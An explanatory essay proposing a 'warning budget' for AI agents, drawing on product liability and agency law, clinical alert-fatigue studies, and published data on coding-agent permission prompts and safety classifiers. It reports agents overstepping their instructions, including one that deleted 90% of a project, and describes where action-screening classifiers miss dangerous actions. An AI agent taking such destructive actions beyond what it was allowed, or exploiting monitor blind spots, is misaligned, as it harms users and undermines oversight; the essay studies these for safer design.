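# How an AI agent should ration its warnings before acting: lessons from product liability and human factors

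## What is a warning budget, and why would an AI agent need one?

A warning budget is a rule that limits how much of a person's attention an AI agent may take up with warnings and determines which risks it warns about. An "agent" here is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. An agent can often foresee many possible harms from a single task. The person it works for may stop reading if it mentions them all, but it may leave out an important one if it mentions only a few.

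The warning budget is a design proposal, and neither law nor engineering has an established doctrine of that name. It draws on product liability law, research on alarms and alerts, and recent studies of people who supervise AI agents. In product liability cases, courts have had to consider how one more warning affects a label that already carries several. The closest concept in the AI literature is the interruption budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which evaluates how agents use a limited amount of user attention over a task.

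### The shared drive

An invented case shows what such a rule has to sort. A firm tells an agent to clear out its shared drive and move the rest to a new storage provider. Before it touches anything, the agent identifies six risks:

1. The version history of the firm's contracts will disappear for good.
2. A personnel folder may become visible to all staff.
3. Links that the firm has sent to clients will break.
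4. The old files that the firm told the agent to delete will go to a bin that keeps them for 30 days.
5. The drive will be down for two hours in the evening.
6. The dates on the files will change.

Every item on the list is accurate, so the agent can't use accuracy to decide which to leave out. The items have little else in common. The version history would be lost permanently. The personnel folder might be exposed, which would hurt employees who never gave the agent an instruction. The 30-day bin is more or less what the firm asked for, the outage will be over by the next morning, and the changed dates matter only to someone who sorts or audits files by date.

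### What counts as a warning

The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. (AI developers sometimes use the word more broadly. Anthropic, in describing the constitution for its Claude models, counts as principals the company itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.) Each of the six items is a flag, a risk that the agent has identified and could mention. A flag becomes a warning when the agent delivers it to the principal before acting, while there is still time to change course. A flag that the agent does not deliver is a suppressed flag. Any workable rule will suppress some flags, so the term carries no blame.

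An approval request stops the agent until the principal says yes or no, and it may or may not contain a warning. For example, a box that shows the migration command above "allow" and "deny" buttons lets the firm block the command but doesn't explain why it might want to. A warning can also work without stopping the agent, for instance as a line in a plan that the firm reads the day before.

A clarifying question moves information the other way, from the principal to the agent. For example, the agent may need to know whether drafts of signed contracts count as old files. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to ask such questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user intends. An agent can sometimes search for the answer instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this choice for several agents that share one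 busy human, and shows that once an agent has finished its other work, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. Searching can't replace a warning, because the agent already has the information and the principal lacks it. But questions and warnings both draw on the principal's attention.

A report after the fact may use the same words as a warning, but it comes too late to affect the action. It still has some use when the principal can undo the effect. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account Anthropic published in March 2026, explains that the company's coding agent may edit files inside a project without a prior check, partly because the user can review those edits afterwards through version control. But a report that the contract history has gone would give the firm nothing to act on.

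Finally, software can block an action without consulting anyone. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) separates blocking from asking by assigning each proposed action to one of three routes: execute, ask or refuse. Blocking the migration would save the contract history but would also stop a move the firm wants. A warning leaves that decision with the principal, who may override the warning by proceeding anyway.

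### Silence and noise

An agent that chooses which warnings to give can err by withholding one that would have changed the principal's decision, or by giving one that the principal had no use for. Failing to foresee a harm is a separate problem, which no rule for choosing among warnings can fix.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the agent can only estimate which flags matter, and its estimates for important and unimportant flags overlap. If the firm's agent mentions only what nobody can undo, it will include the contract history but may omit the personnel folder, since an administrator can close the folder again in a minute (though nobody can make colleagues forget what they read in it). If the agent instead mentions anything staff or clients would notice, it will include the personnel folder, but also the broken links, the outage and perhaps the file dates.

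Anthropic has published figures for the same trade-off in a related problem. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent, a second model called a classifier decides in two stages whether an action may go ahead. The first stage is a fast filter instructed to err toward blocking. It wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff, and it missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter has stopped, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the size of that rise is uncertain, but the second stage could not have reduced misses, because it can only release actions the filter has stopped.

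The trade-off holds for a given quality of judgement, but better judgement can reduce both errors. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models are better both at detecting risk and at discerning what the user intended. More information also helps. The flag about the personnel folder is worded as a possibility, but if the agent first checks whether the folder's access settings will survive the move, it can either drop the flag or state it as a certainty.

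A needless warning uses up a person's attention, and after enough of them the principal may stop reading any warnings carefully, including the important ones. Anthropic's classifier mostly avoids this problem because when it blocks a harmless action, a machine usually just retries once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company suspects that many of them click by reflex.

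### How agents ask for permission

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. They relied on public documentation for the production systems, so they may have missed undocumented features. Three ways of involving the user are the most common, and many products combine them. In 16 of the 21 systems, someone can set the agent's scope, meaning the folders, tools and networks it can reach. In 15, the agent pauses for approval during its work. In 14, someone can write a policy, which may be a formal rule or a text file of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

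Requests for approval during the work come closest to warnings. Some agents pause for approval before nearly every action. Others, among them OpenAI's Codex, work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and pause only when they need to reach outside it. Some designs let the user answer only yes or no, while others can remember a yes or let the user edit the action first. Agents that pause before nearly every action quickly produce a lot of prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to refactor an authentication module, a single task that can set off dozens of them.

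Vendors have tried several ways to reduce approval prompts. An "always allow" button stops repeated prompts, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. A correctly configured sandbox removes many prompts (84% in Claude Code, according to Anthropic). Cognition's coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. These remedies determine how often the agent stops, but not which consequences the principal hears about.

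The principal often sees little information when the agent stops for approval. Wang and colleagues found that some prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, and that the most common kind shows the raw text of a command. A few products add an explanation of the risk. The most detailed displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after or an outline of the plan, accompany the rarer kinds of approval. Most approval requests in daily use therefore contain no warning in the sense defined above. For example, a manager at the firm could read the whole migration command without learning anything about contract history.

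### Risk screening since the survey

Wang and colleagues favour a different remedy, which they call risk-adaptive screening. Software estimates the risk of each action and interrupts the user only for the dangerous ones. They cite RTBAS, a research prototype that stopped every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness, and say that no production system has adopted the approach.

That statement no longer holds, and it was doubtful at the time. The survey's appendix describes Codex as a tool that "approximates" the pattern and lists Cursor, another coding tool, among the systems that prompt only above a risk threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) also announced a research preview of auto mode on 24 March, before the survey's cut-off.

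Releases since then strongly support this. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in late April. A separate agent grades each request to leave the sandbox, weighing the user's intent and the likely impact, and Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and its product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions generally. Cursor introduced the same kind of classifier in *Auto-review Run Mode*, and *Run Modes* recommends that setting to most people.

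The survey by Wang and colleagues proposed that a dangerous action trigger a prompt, but in Claude Code and Codex it usually triggers a refusal, which goes back to the agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent must then find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, so the user heard about three. Cursor's classifier can ask the user directly.

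A screen of this sort would do part of the job of warning on the shared drive. If the agent tried to publish the personnel folder on an outside website, a classifier would very probably stop it. The loss of the contract history is harder to catch, because it follows from a task the firm requested. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them. The reviewer decides whether an action should run, so if it approves the migration, the firm loses the version history without being told.

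Anthropic sets a stricter standard for its classifier, under which anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise a mass deletion. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

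The firm may not yet have consented to losing its contract history. It agreed to change providers, but it has no view on the loss because it does not know that the move would cause it. The agent cannot find that view by reading the instruction more closely. Refusing would also serve the firm badly, since it still wants to change providers. If the agent tells the firm beforehand, someone can save the earlier contract versions and let the migration run that evening.

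## What does product liability law say about adding one more warning?

The firm with the shared drive would want to hear about its contract history and, for similar reasons, the personnel folder and perhaps the broken links too. Courts have dealt with this accumulation of warnings for decades in failure-to-warn cases, where an injured person claims that the maker or seller of a product should have told users about a danger or explained how to avoid it. Even if the product works exactly as its designers intended, the missing information alone can make it defective.

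The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* contains a widely used statement of the US rule on warnings. It summarizes case law and was published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. *Warning! Failure to Read this Article May Be Hazardous* (Bowbeer, Lumish and Cohen, 2000) reproduces section 2(c), under which a product is defective for inadequate warnings only if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm and their omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". A maker can therefore leave out warnings about some risks it foresees. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the standard for warnings has drifted toward ordinary negligence.

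Official comments explain how to apply the section. Under comment i, the injured person must prove that adequate warnings were missing, and imagining a "hypothetical better warning" doesn't prove it. Comment j deals with dilution, which occurs when adding a warning makes the existing ones less effective. It cautions that users may ignore warnings about obvious or generally known risks, and that such warnings may weaken the ones about risks people don't know. It covers only warnings that tell people what they already know, but a federal appeals court had made a much broader claim ten years earlier.

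### Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products

On the night of Sunday 27 January 1985, Eugene Cotton was tending propane heaters at a building site in Tysons Corner, Virginia. His employer, the concrete contractor Miller & Long, used the heaters to cure concrete in freezing weather, inside areas wrapped from ceiling to floor in plastic sheeting. Cotton's job included replacing gas cylinders as they ran low. He and a co-worker left the used cylinders on the same floor, which was the company's normal weekend practice. His superiors had told him to close the valves, but that night he didn't. Gas escaped and caught fire, and Cotton was severely burned. Investigators found 35 used cylinders that still held gas, with their valves wide open.

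Cotton sued Buckeye, which supplied the cylinders. The cylinders' labels warned that the gas was flammable and that the cylinders did not belong in living areas. Cotton said four warnings were missing: that propane can explode, that users should shut the valves on used cylinders, that they should not use or store cylinders in enclosed, unventilated areas, and that gas can escape from cylinders that seem empty. A jury found for him, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

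The appeals court agreed with the judge. Williams (1988), in *Eugene A. Cotton, Appellant, v. Buckeye Gas Products Company*, wrote for the court that adding a warning seems to have almost no drawbacks when people examine an accident afterwards. In his view, the main drawback is that users must spend more time and effort on a longer label. Each addition also "dilutes the punch of every other item". Buckeye had responded to this problem by putting a brief message on the cylinders and giving customers a longer safety pamphlet, which told users to keep valves closed, use cylinders only in ventilated areas and store spare ones outdoors. A copy hung on the bulletin board at Cotton's site.

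### The hindsight argument

Williams also objected to the way Cotton had made his comparison. His reasoning applies to any list of warnings:

1. After an accident, everyone knows which danger caused it, so a line about that danger looks both valuable and cheap.
2. Before the accident, the maker faced many possible accidents and could not know which one would happen.
3. If the maker should have printed this line, it should also have printed every other line of equal value. Williams measured value by the scope and probability of the danger that a line would avert, and by how much the line would change what users do.
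4. A court should therefore compare the actual label with one that carries the missing line and all the others of equal value.
5. On that longer label, the missing line has to compete for the user's attention. The injured person needs some reason to think that the longer label would have worked better, and Cotton had offered none.

Judge Posner reasoned the same way in *Robinson v. McNeil Consumer Healthcare*, a 2010 drug case quoted by Bexis, who blogs about drug and device litigation from the defence side. The plaintiff wanted the label to mention rashes as an early sign of serious skin reactions. Posner replied that the label would then have to describe every other serious disease the drug might cause, however rarely.

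The argument makes the right comparison but leaves the result open. Suppose a label has four lines of equal value and a user has a 50% chance of taking in each one, so the average user takes in two. If the maker adds eight more lines of the same value and the chance for each line drops to 20%, every original line loses more than half its effect, yet the average user now takes in 2.4 lines. The longer label does worse only if the chance falls below about 17%. These invented numbers show that extra lines can make each warning much less effective while the longer label still prevents more accidents. Williams assumed "short attention spans" and offered no measurements of how people read labels.

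The third step also depends on the omitted danger having seemed no more important than many others before the accident. Someone ranking the dangers of a propane cylinder beforehand might well have put an open valve near the top. If one missing warning clearly ranks above the rest, the maker can add it without having to add the others.

Dilution was only one of the reasons Cotton lost. The court held that Buckeye could reasonably rely on Miller & Long, which had its own safety department and had turned down Buckeye's offer of training, to instruct its workers. It also held that no further warning would have prevented the accident. Cotton knew that gas from an open valve could burn him, and he had ignored a direct instruction to close the valves. Williams, sitting in Washington, applied Virginia law under an older Restatement, and he declined to follow several federal decisions that had let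 juries decide similar cases. *Cotton* is therefore better authority for a way of reasoning than for any particular label length.

### Are warnings nearly free?

Other courts have counted only the cost of printing the warning. In *Ross Laboratories v. Thies* (1986), an infant suffered serious injuries after swallowing an undiluted liquid glucose product. The Alaska Supreme Court wrote that adding print to a label usually costs so little that "the balance must always be struck in favor of the obligation to warn". On that view, one more warning about a hidden danger almost always passes the test.

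Rheingold and Feinglass (1997), in *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, defend this approach and oppose weighing the costs and benefits of warnings at all. Rheingold, a trial lawyer, was an adviser on the Restatement. They argue that courts rightly refuse to treat a consumer's reading time as a cost, and that judges have no sound way to measure how useful a warning is. They are also sceptical about information overload, because even a long label can use position, type size and colour to draw attention to the most serious risks.

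Rheingold and Feinglass's best example is the notice on products that contain phenylalanine, which can cause brain damage in people with the rare condition phenylketonuria. They doubt that anyone else resents seeing it. The example is persuasive, but it depends on readers who know they have the condition and look for the notice. Everyone else can skip it at a glance. The firm with the shared drive doesn't know that its contract history is in danger, so it has no reason to search a long message for a warning about it.

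Rheingold and Feinglass also cite law professors and economists who argue that more information helps consumers, because people compare products on a few selected attributes. That evidence is about shopping, however, and Rheingold and Feinglass themselves say that lawsuits over warnings rarely concern the decision to buy. Most involve someone already using the product, as Cotton was. Unlike a shopper comparing products, someone halfway through a job may not be looking for any information.

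Their point about measurement is harder to answer, and their opponents partly concede it. Bowbeer and colleagues, who write from the defendants' side, argue that each new warning takes attention from the others and that juries overlook this. But they accept that nobody can say precisely when a label reaches overload, so defendants have trouble persuading a judge or jury that one particular warning would have been too many.

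Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, accepts that costs and benefits matter and that too many warnings can undermine one another, but he is more concerned about what sellers would do if nobody could sue them. In his example, someone who wants to barbecue inside an apartment considers buying an outdoor gas grill. The buyer expects smoke but may not realise that a gas leak in a closed room could cause an explosion. If the seller explains this, it loses the sale, so without liability it has a reason to keep quiet. Geistfeld also thinks juries can judge warnings competently.

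A company that sells an AI agent may have a similar motive. Customers notice interruptions immediately but may never learn about a warning the agent withheld. A limit on warnings could therefore make the product more pleasant and easier to sell even when it leaves customers worse informed. A warning budget may still be justified, but this motive is a reason to be careful about letting the seller alone decide how small the budget should be.

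### Specifying the better warning

Both Cotton's complaint and Williams's reply depend on what a better label would have looked like, but many courts don't require the injured person to produce one. Twerski and Henderson (2015) complain in *Fixing Failure to Warn* that plaintiffs in those courts need only assert that the warnings were inadequate, without proposing better wording or proving that it would have helped. By contrast, most American courts require a plaintiff who challenges a product's design to present a specific "reasonable alternative design" and prove that it would have reduced or prevented the harm.

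Twerski and Henderson, the reporters who drafted the Restatement, helped create this difference. They now think it was a mistake and propose that plaintiffs should have to offer a "reasonable alternative warning". Without the proposed wording, a court can't weigh the drawbacks of adding it or judge whether it would have changed the plaintiff's behaviour. Many courts presume that the plaintiff would have heeded an adequate warning, and a company can hardly rebut that presumption when nobody has written the warning.

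A commenter on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, replied to a review of the article by defending the presumption, pointing out how hard it is for injured people to prove that they would have acted on a warning they never received. That is a fair objection to removing the presumption, but it doesn't excuse a plaintiff from saying what the warning should have been.

Requiring the plaintiff to write out the missing line would not be enough to remove hindsight, because the plaintiff could still write a label about a single accident. In *Meyerhoff v. Michelin Tire Corp.* (1994), which Bowbeer and colleagues quote, a federal court in Kansas held that an injured person can't just draw up a warning limited to the dangers of that accident, without showing that it would have been adequate and that the maker could have communicated it as proposed. Together with *Cotton*, this gives a demanding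 but sensible test of whether a complete alternative label, including everything else that deserved a place on it, would have done better.

### From a label to an agent

Product liability law could apply to two kinds of warning involving AI agents. A company may have to warn customers about the agent it sells, just as Buckeye had to warn about propane. The agent may also warn its principal about something it is about to do, and a warning budget concerns only these warnings. Lawsuits so far have mostly tested the company's duty to warn customers. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that several courts have treated failure-to-warn claims as potentially viable, though the most relevant cases were still at a preliminary stage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.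 According to *Explainability matters* (2025), a product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a consumer is entitled to expect, considering its presentation and foreseeable use, among other things.

Neither development tells an agent which flags to deliver. For that, the label cases offer an analogy, and it holds only in part.

A manufacturer prints one warning for many strangers, some expert and some careless, long before any of them uses the product, so the warning has to cover every common use. An agent usually addresses one principal about one action and can choose when to do it. It can leave out risks the principal already understands and the dangers of actions it won't take. On the shared drive, the agent had six flags, and perhaps two or three deserved a warning. Williams's worry about a label that would "fill a volume" hardly applies to a message of three lines.

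The problem returns when the agent acts all day. A cylinder label stays the same length however often someone uses the cylinder, but an agent can produce a new warning for every task. The user has to notice each one among the others in the same message and everything else the agent sent that week. A fair test for an agent therefore compares two rules over a long run of tasks.

Suppose the firm's agent gives no warning about the personnel folder, and staff read one another's files. A manager may say that one more warning would have prevented this. The manager should state the rule that would have produced it, such as "warn us whenever more people may be able to see a file". If that rule would produce only five warnings in a month of ordinary work, the agent should probably have given this one. But if it would produce five hundred, the manager has to consider whether anyone would still have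 been reading them when the important one arrived.

An agent can make this comparison easier than it was in *Cotton* by recording its flags as it works, along with how serious and how likely each risk seemed at the time. The firm then doesn't have to reconstruct the competing items after the harm. It can apply the proposed rule to the record and count the warnings. The record will still omit any risk the agent failed to foresee.

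An agent can also reduce a danger instead of only warning about it. Under the Restatement rule that Twerski and Henderson quote, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of leaving a significant risk in place and warning about it. The firm's agent may be able to save the earlier contract versions before it starts the migration, if its instructions and access allow that. This would protect the contracts better than a warning and take almost none of the firm's attention.

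An agent that waits for an answer to its warning also holds up the task, which a label doesn't do. And the person warned may not be the person at risk. Cotton's employer had the pamphlet, but Cotton got burned. Product law sometimes lets a supplier rely on an intermediary like the employer. The American Law Institute reports that the Utah Supreme Court adopted comment i's standard, "reasonableness in the circumstances", for deciding when a supplier may do so. By the same reasoning, an agent that warns the firm about the personnel folder has done enough for the employees only if it has good reason to expect the firm to protect them.

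### The duty to inform a principal

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is closer to an AI agent's situation than product liability law in one respect, because it starts from a relationship with a particular principal. Under section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a human agent must use reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. This duty applies when the agent has reason to know that the principal would want the facts, or when the facts are material to the agent's duties. It is subject to what the principal has indicated, and it does not apply where disclosure would violate a superior duty to someone else.

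A computer program owes no such duty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the same Restatement's comment that a program can't be an agent at common law and is "at present" an instrument of the person who uses it. Some scholars dispute this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also finds that agency law doesn't directly fit AI agents, but suggests that computer scientists can learn from it. Section 8.11 is therefore useful here only as a model for design.

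An AI agent that followed Section 8.11 would disclose more than one that followed *Cotton*. A product maker has to decide what a reasonable warning to the public would contain, while a human agent has to consider what this particular principal would want to know. The firm would plainly want to know about the contract history, and the agent has every reason to realise that. Section 8.11 doesn't mention the principal's limited attention, although "reasonable effort" leaves some room to consider it.

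An agent has more freedom to stay silent when its principal has asked not to be told. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) covers a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as representing the other side in a deal. The agent must first disclose all material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, but it may omit facts that the principal has indicated it already knows or does not wish to know. A firm could similarly set a warning budget by telling its AI agent which kinds of risk it doesn't want to hear about. That instruction would justify silence about the changed file dates. It would be a weaker excuse for silence about the personnel folder, because the employees whose files are in it never agreed to the instruction.

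## Does each extra warning weaken the others?

In *Cotton*, Williams assumed that each extra warning weakens the others. Researchers have since measured how people respond to repeated warnings, mostly in clinics, where software alerts doctors about the drugs they prescribe, and more recently among people who approve a coding agent's actions. In several of these settings, people respond less as warnings accumulate. The cause is less clear, and it matters because different causes call for different remedies.

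### Overload, habituation and distrust

Overload happens when a person gets more information at once than they have time or concentration to sort. If the firm's agent sends all six flags about the shared drive in one message, a manager reading it between meetings may miss the line about contract history. Overload should get worse as more warnings arrive together and as the surrounding work gets harder. It shouldn't affect someone who gets one short warning a day, even after years. The remedy is to send fewer warnings at a time, or to send them when the person has less to deal with.

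Habituation means that people respond less to a warning after seeing it, or ones like it, repeatedly. It can happen even when someone gets only one warning at a time. If the agent ends every plan with the same sentence about broken links, the manager may read it in the first week and skip it by the third. The response to a new warning should therefore be strongest early and then decline. Retiring old warnings or changing how they look should help, but shortening the message would do little if the remaining lines are the same as yesterday's.

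False alarms make people distrust warnings. If the agent has warned ten times that a folder might become visible to all staff, and the folder was safe each time, the manager has reason to expect that it will be safe the eleventh time. Psychologists use the term "probability matching" for a tendency to act on a signal about as often as it proves correct. If people respond this way, the share of false alarms matters more than the number of warnings, and a run of correct warnings should make people more responsive. The remedy is to make warnings more accurate, which the agent can do by checking the folder before it warns.

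An agent that warns too much will often cause all three problems together, so they can't be told apart by counting ignored warnings. The remedies can also conflict. Redesigning a familiar warning may get a habituated reader to notice it again, but if the warning is usually false, the reader will learn to distrust the new design too.

### Reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One was overload, in which they included false alarms, and the other was habituation, which they called desensitization. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centres in and around New York City.

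The software produced two kinds of alert. Clinical reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, and recommended care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening. Drug alerts appeared during prescribing and warned of an allergy or a risky combination of drugs. The data included about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so a further fall in acceptance of drug alerts would have been hard to detect.

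Ancker and colleagues compared each clinician's rate of accepting reminders with several features of their work. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any given reminder. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower chance. A reminder counted as repeated if the same clinician received it about the same patient within a year. These reductions are relative, so a 30% reduction lowers an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, so general busyness does not explain the result.

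A 30% fall is large enough that a longer list could do less good in total, a possibility that Williams left open. Suppose each added reminder lowers the acceptance rate by the same 30%, and count the acceptances from a single reminder as 1. Two reminders would then produce 1.4 acceptances, three 1.47, four 1.37 and five 1.2. On these assumptions, the third reminder adds almost nothing and the fourth reduces the total. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit.

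That calculation is only an illustration, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than adding reminders to the same clinician's screen. Clinicians who receive many reminders may have patients who differ in ways the records don't capture. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, nearly twice as likely for each additional alert, although overload should make them less likely to. Ancker and colleagues suspect a hidden factor, such as patients who take many drugs. A hidden factor could also have made the 30% figure too high or too low.

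To look for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one, about flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. They concluded that their data fitted overload and did not support desensitization.

But the evidence against habituation is much weaker than the evidence for overload. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Someone who has stopped reading a familiar kind of box may ignore a new reminder in it from the first day, leaving no early peak for responses to fall from. In an earlier randomised study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

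Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. But a clinician may also ignore a repeat because it is familiar or because they have already made the decision. When clinicians had overridden the first instance of a reminder, they overrode about 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. A doctor with a good reason to decline a test in March may still have that reason in June. Whichever explanation is right, an agent should avoid repeating a warning that its principal has already answered unless something relevant has changed.

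Other research that Ancker and colleagues cite is divided on the effect of volume. In one small study, expert reviewers identified the drug-interaction alerts that clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor linked to those mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced the odds that recipients would recall a message's content by 41%. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Comparisons across studies may miss an effect, because the alert systems also differ in how often they are right.

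### Reading override rates

Articles about alert fatigue often begin with very high override rates. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles on drug-allergy alerts. In the largest study it describes in detail, clinicians overrode 81% of 158,023 alerts, and in another, 91% of 1,302. At two large academic medical centres, the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026), a narrative review of literature up to March 2024, reports override rates consistently above 90% for alerts about interactions between drugs.

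These override rates are a poor measure of dilution because they don't measure the heed rate, which is the share of delivered warnings that the principal reads and takes into account. Someone can take a warning into account and still proceed. If nine in ten alerts concern prescriptions that are fine, a doctor who reads every alert and always decides correctly will override 90% of them. Doctors in the allergy studies often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or that the benefit outweighed the risk. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported what happened to patients, and in that study overridden allergy alerts did not often lead to harm.

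Légat and colleagues mainly blame poor accuracy. The software may warn about a whole class of drugs because the patient once reacted to one of them, and allergy lists may mix true allergies with ordinary side effects. Doctors are more likely to accept an alert about the exact drug that caused the earlier reaction, as we would expect if they distrust inaccurate alerts. They are also more likely to accept alerts they rarely see, which is consistent with both distrust and habituation.

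The review also warns that fatigue from one kind of alert may reduce responses to other kinds. If so, a pointless warning about file dates makes the manager less likely to read the one about contract history. Otherwise, the agent only needs to limit each kind of warning separately. The clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied overrode nearly all their drug alerts, yet those who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. This is some evidence against a strong spillover, though hidden differences between patients could again explain the result.

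### Approving a coding agent's commands

Unlike a doctor, who receives alerts about their own decisions, an agent's principal has to judge an action the agent proposes. Anthropic tested this situation before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

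The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and this rate did not change with session length.

Habituation could explain the decline, but so could distrust, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. Tiredness or a wish to finish could also explain it. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start.

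For the design of an agent, the low rate at which testers caught dangerous commands early in a session matters more than the later decline. Testers let through roughly five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen relatively few prompts. Limiting prompts to keep everyone at that early level would still let most dangerous commands through. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. They may also have failed to understand the command, or cared little about an environment that wasn't theirs.

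Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the artificial setting may have made people less careful than they would be with their own files. The prompts also asked for approval without explaining the danger, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a warning such as "this will permanently delete the contract history". Users reject a much larger share of Claude's plans than of its permission prompts, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

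Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the prompts alone. Still, it makes it harder to attribute the testers' poor performance entirely to the artificial setting.

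### Switching the prompts off

Measurements of declining attention leave out people who stop receiving prompts altogether. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command, because interpreters can run almost any program. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

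62% of users had turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that bypass mode. These figures don't show why, and some users may have been working in a disposable environment where nothing could go wrong. But Anthropic says one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

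With ordinary dilution, an extra prompt slightly weakens the response to the others. But when a user gives up and turns prompts off, the response to every later prompt of that kind falls to zero at once. If an agent delivered its warnings inside routine approval requests, the user would stop seeing those warnings too. Delivering them separately would be safer, because a firm could then silence questions about ordinary commands and still receive warnings about its contract history.

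Some public reports describe what can happen after users stop checking. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused their access to files, or could have. They counted problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80, automatic approval (known in slang as "YOLO mode") had let the agent act unchecked, and in 31 the approval request had not made the command's effect clear, with some reports falling into both groups.

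In one report, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other users still received prompts but couldn't judge them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Dilution doesn't explain why users couldn't judge these prompts, because a prompt like this would be just as uninformative if it were the only one they saw.

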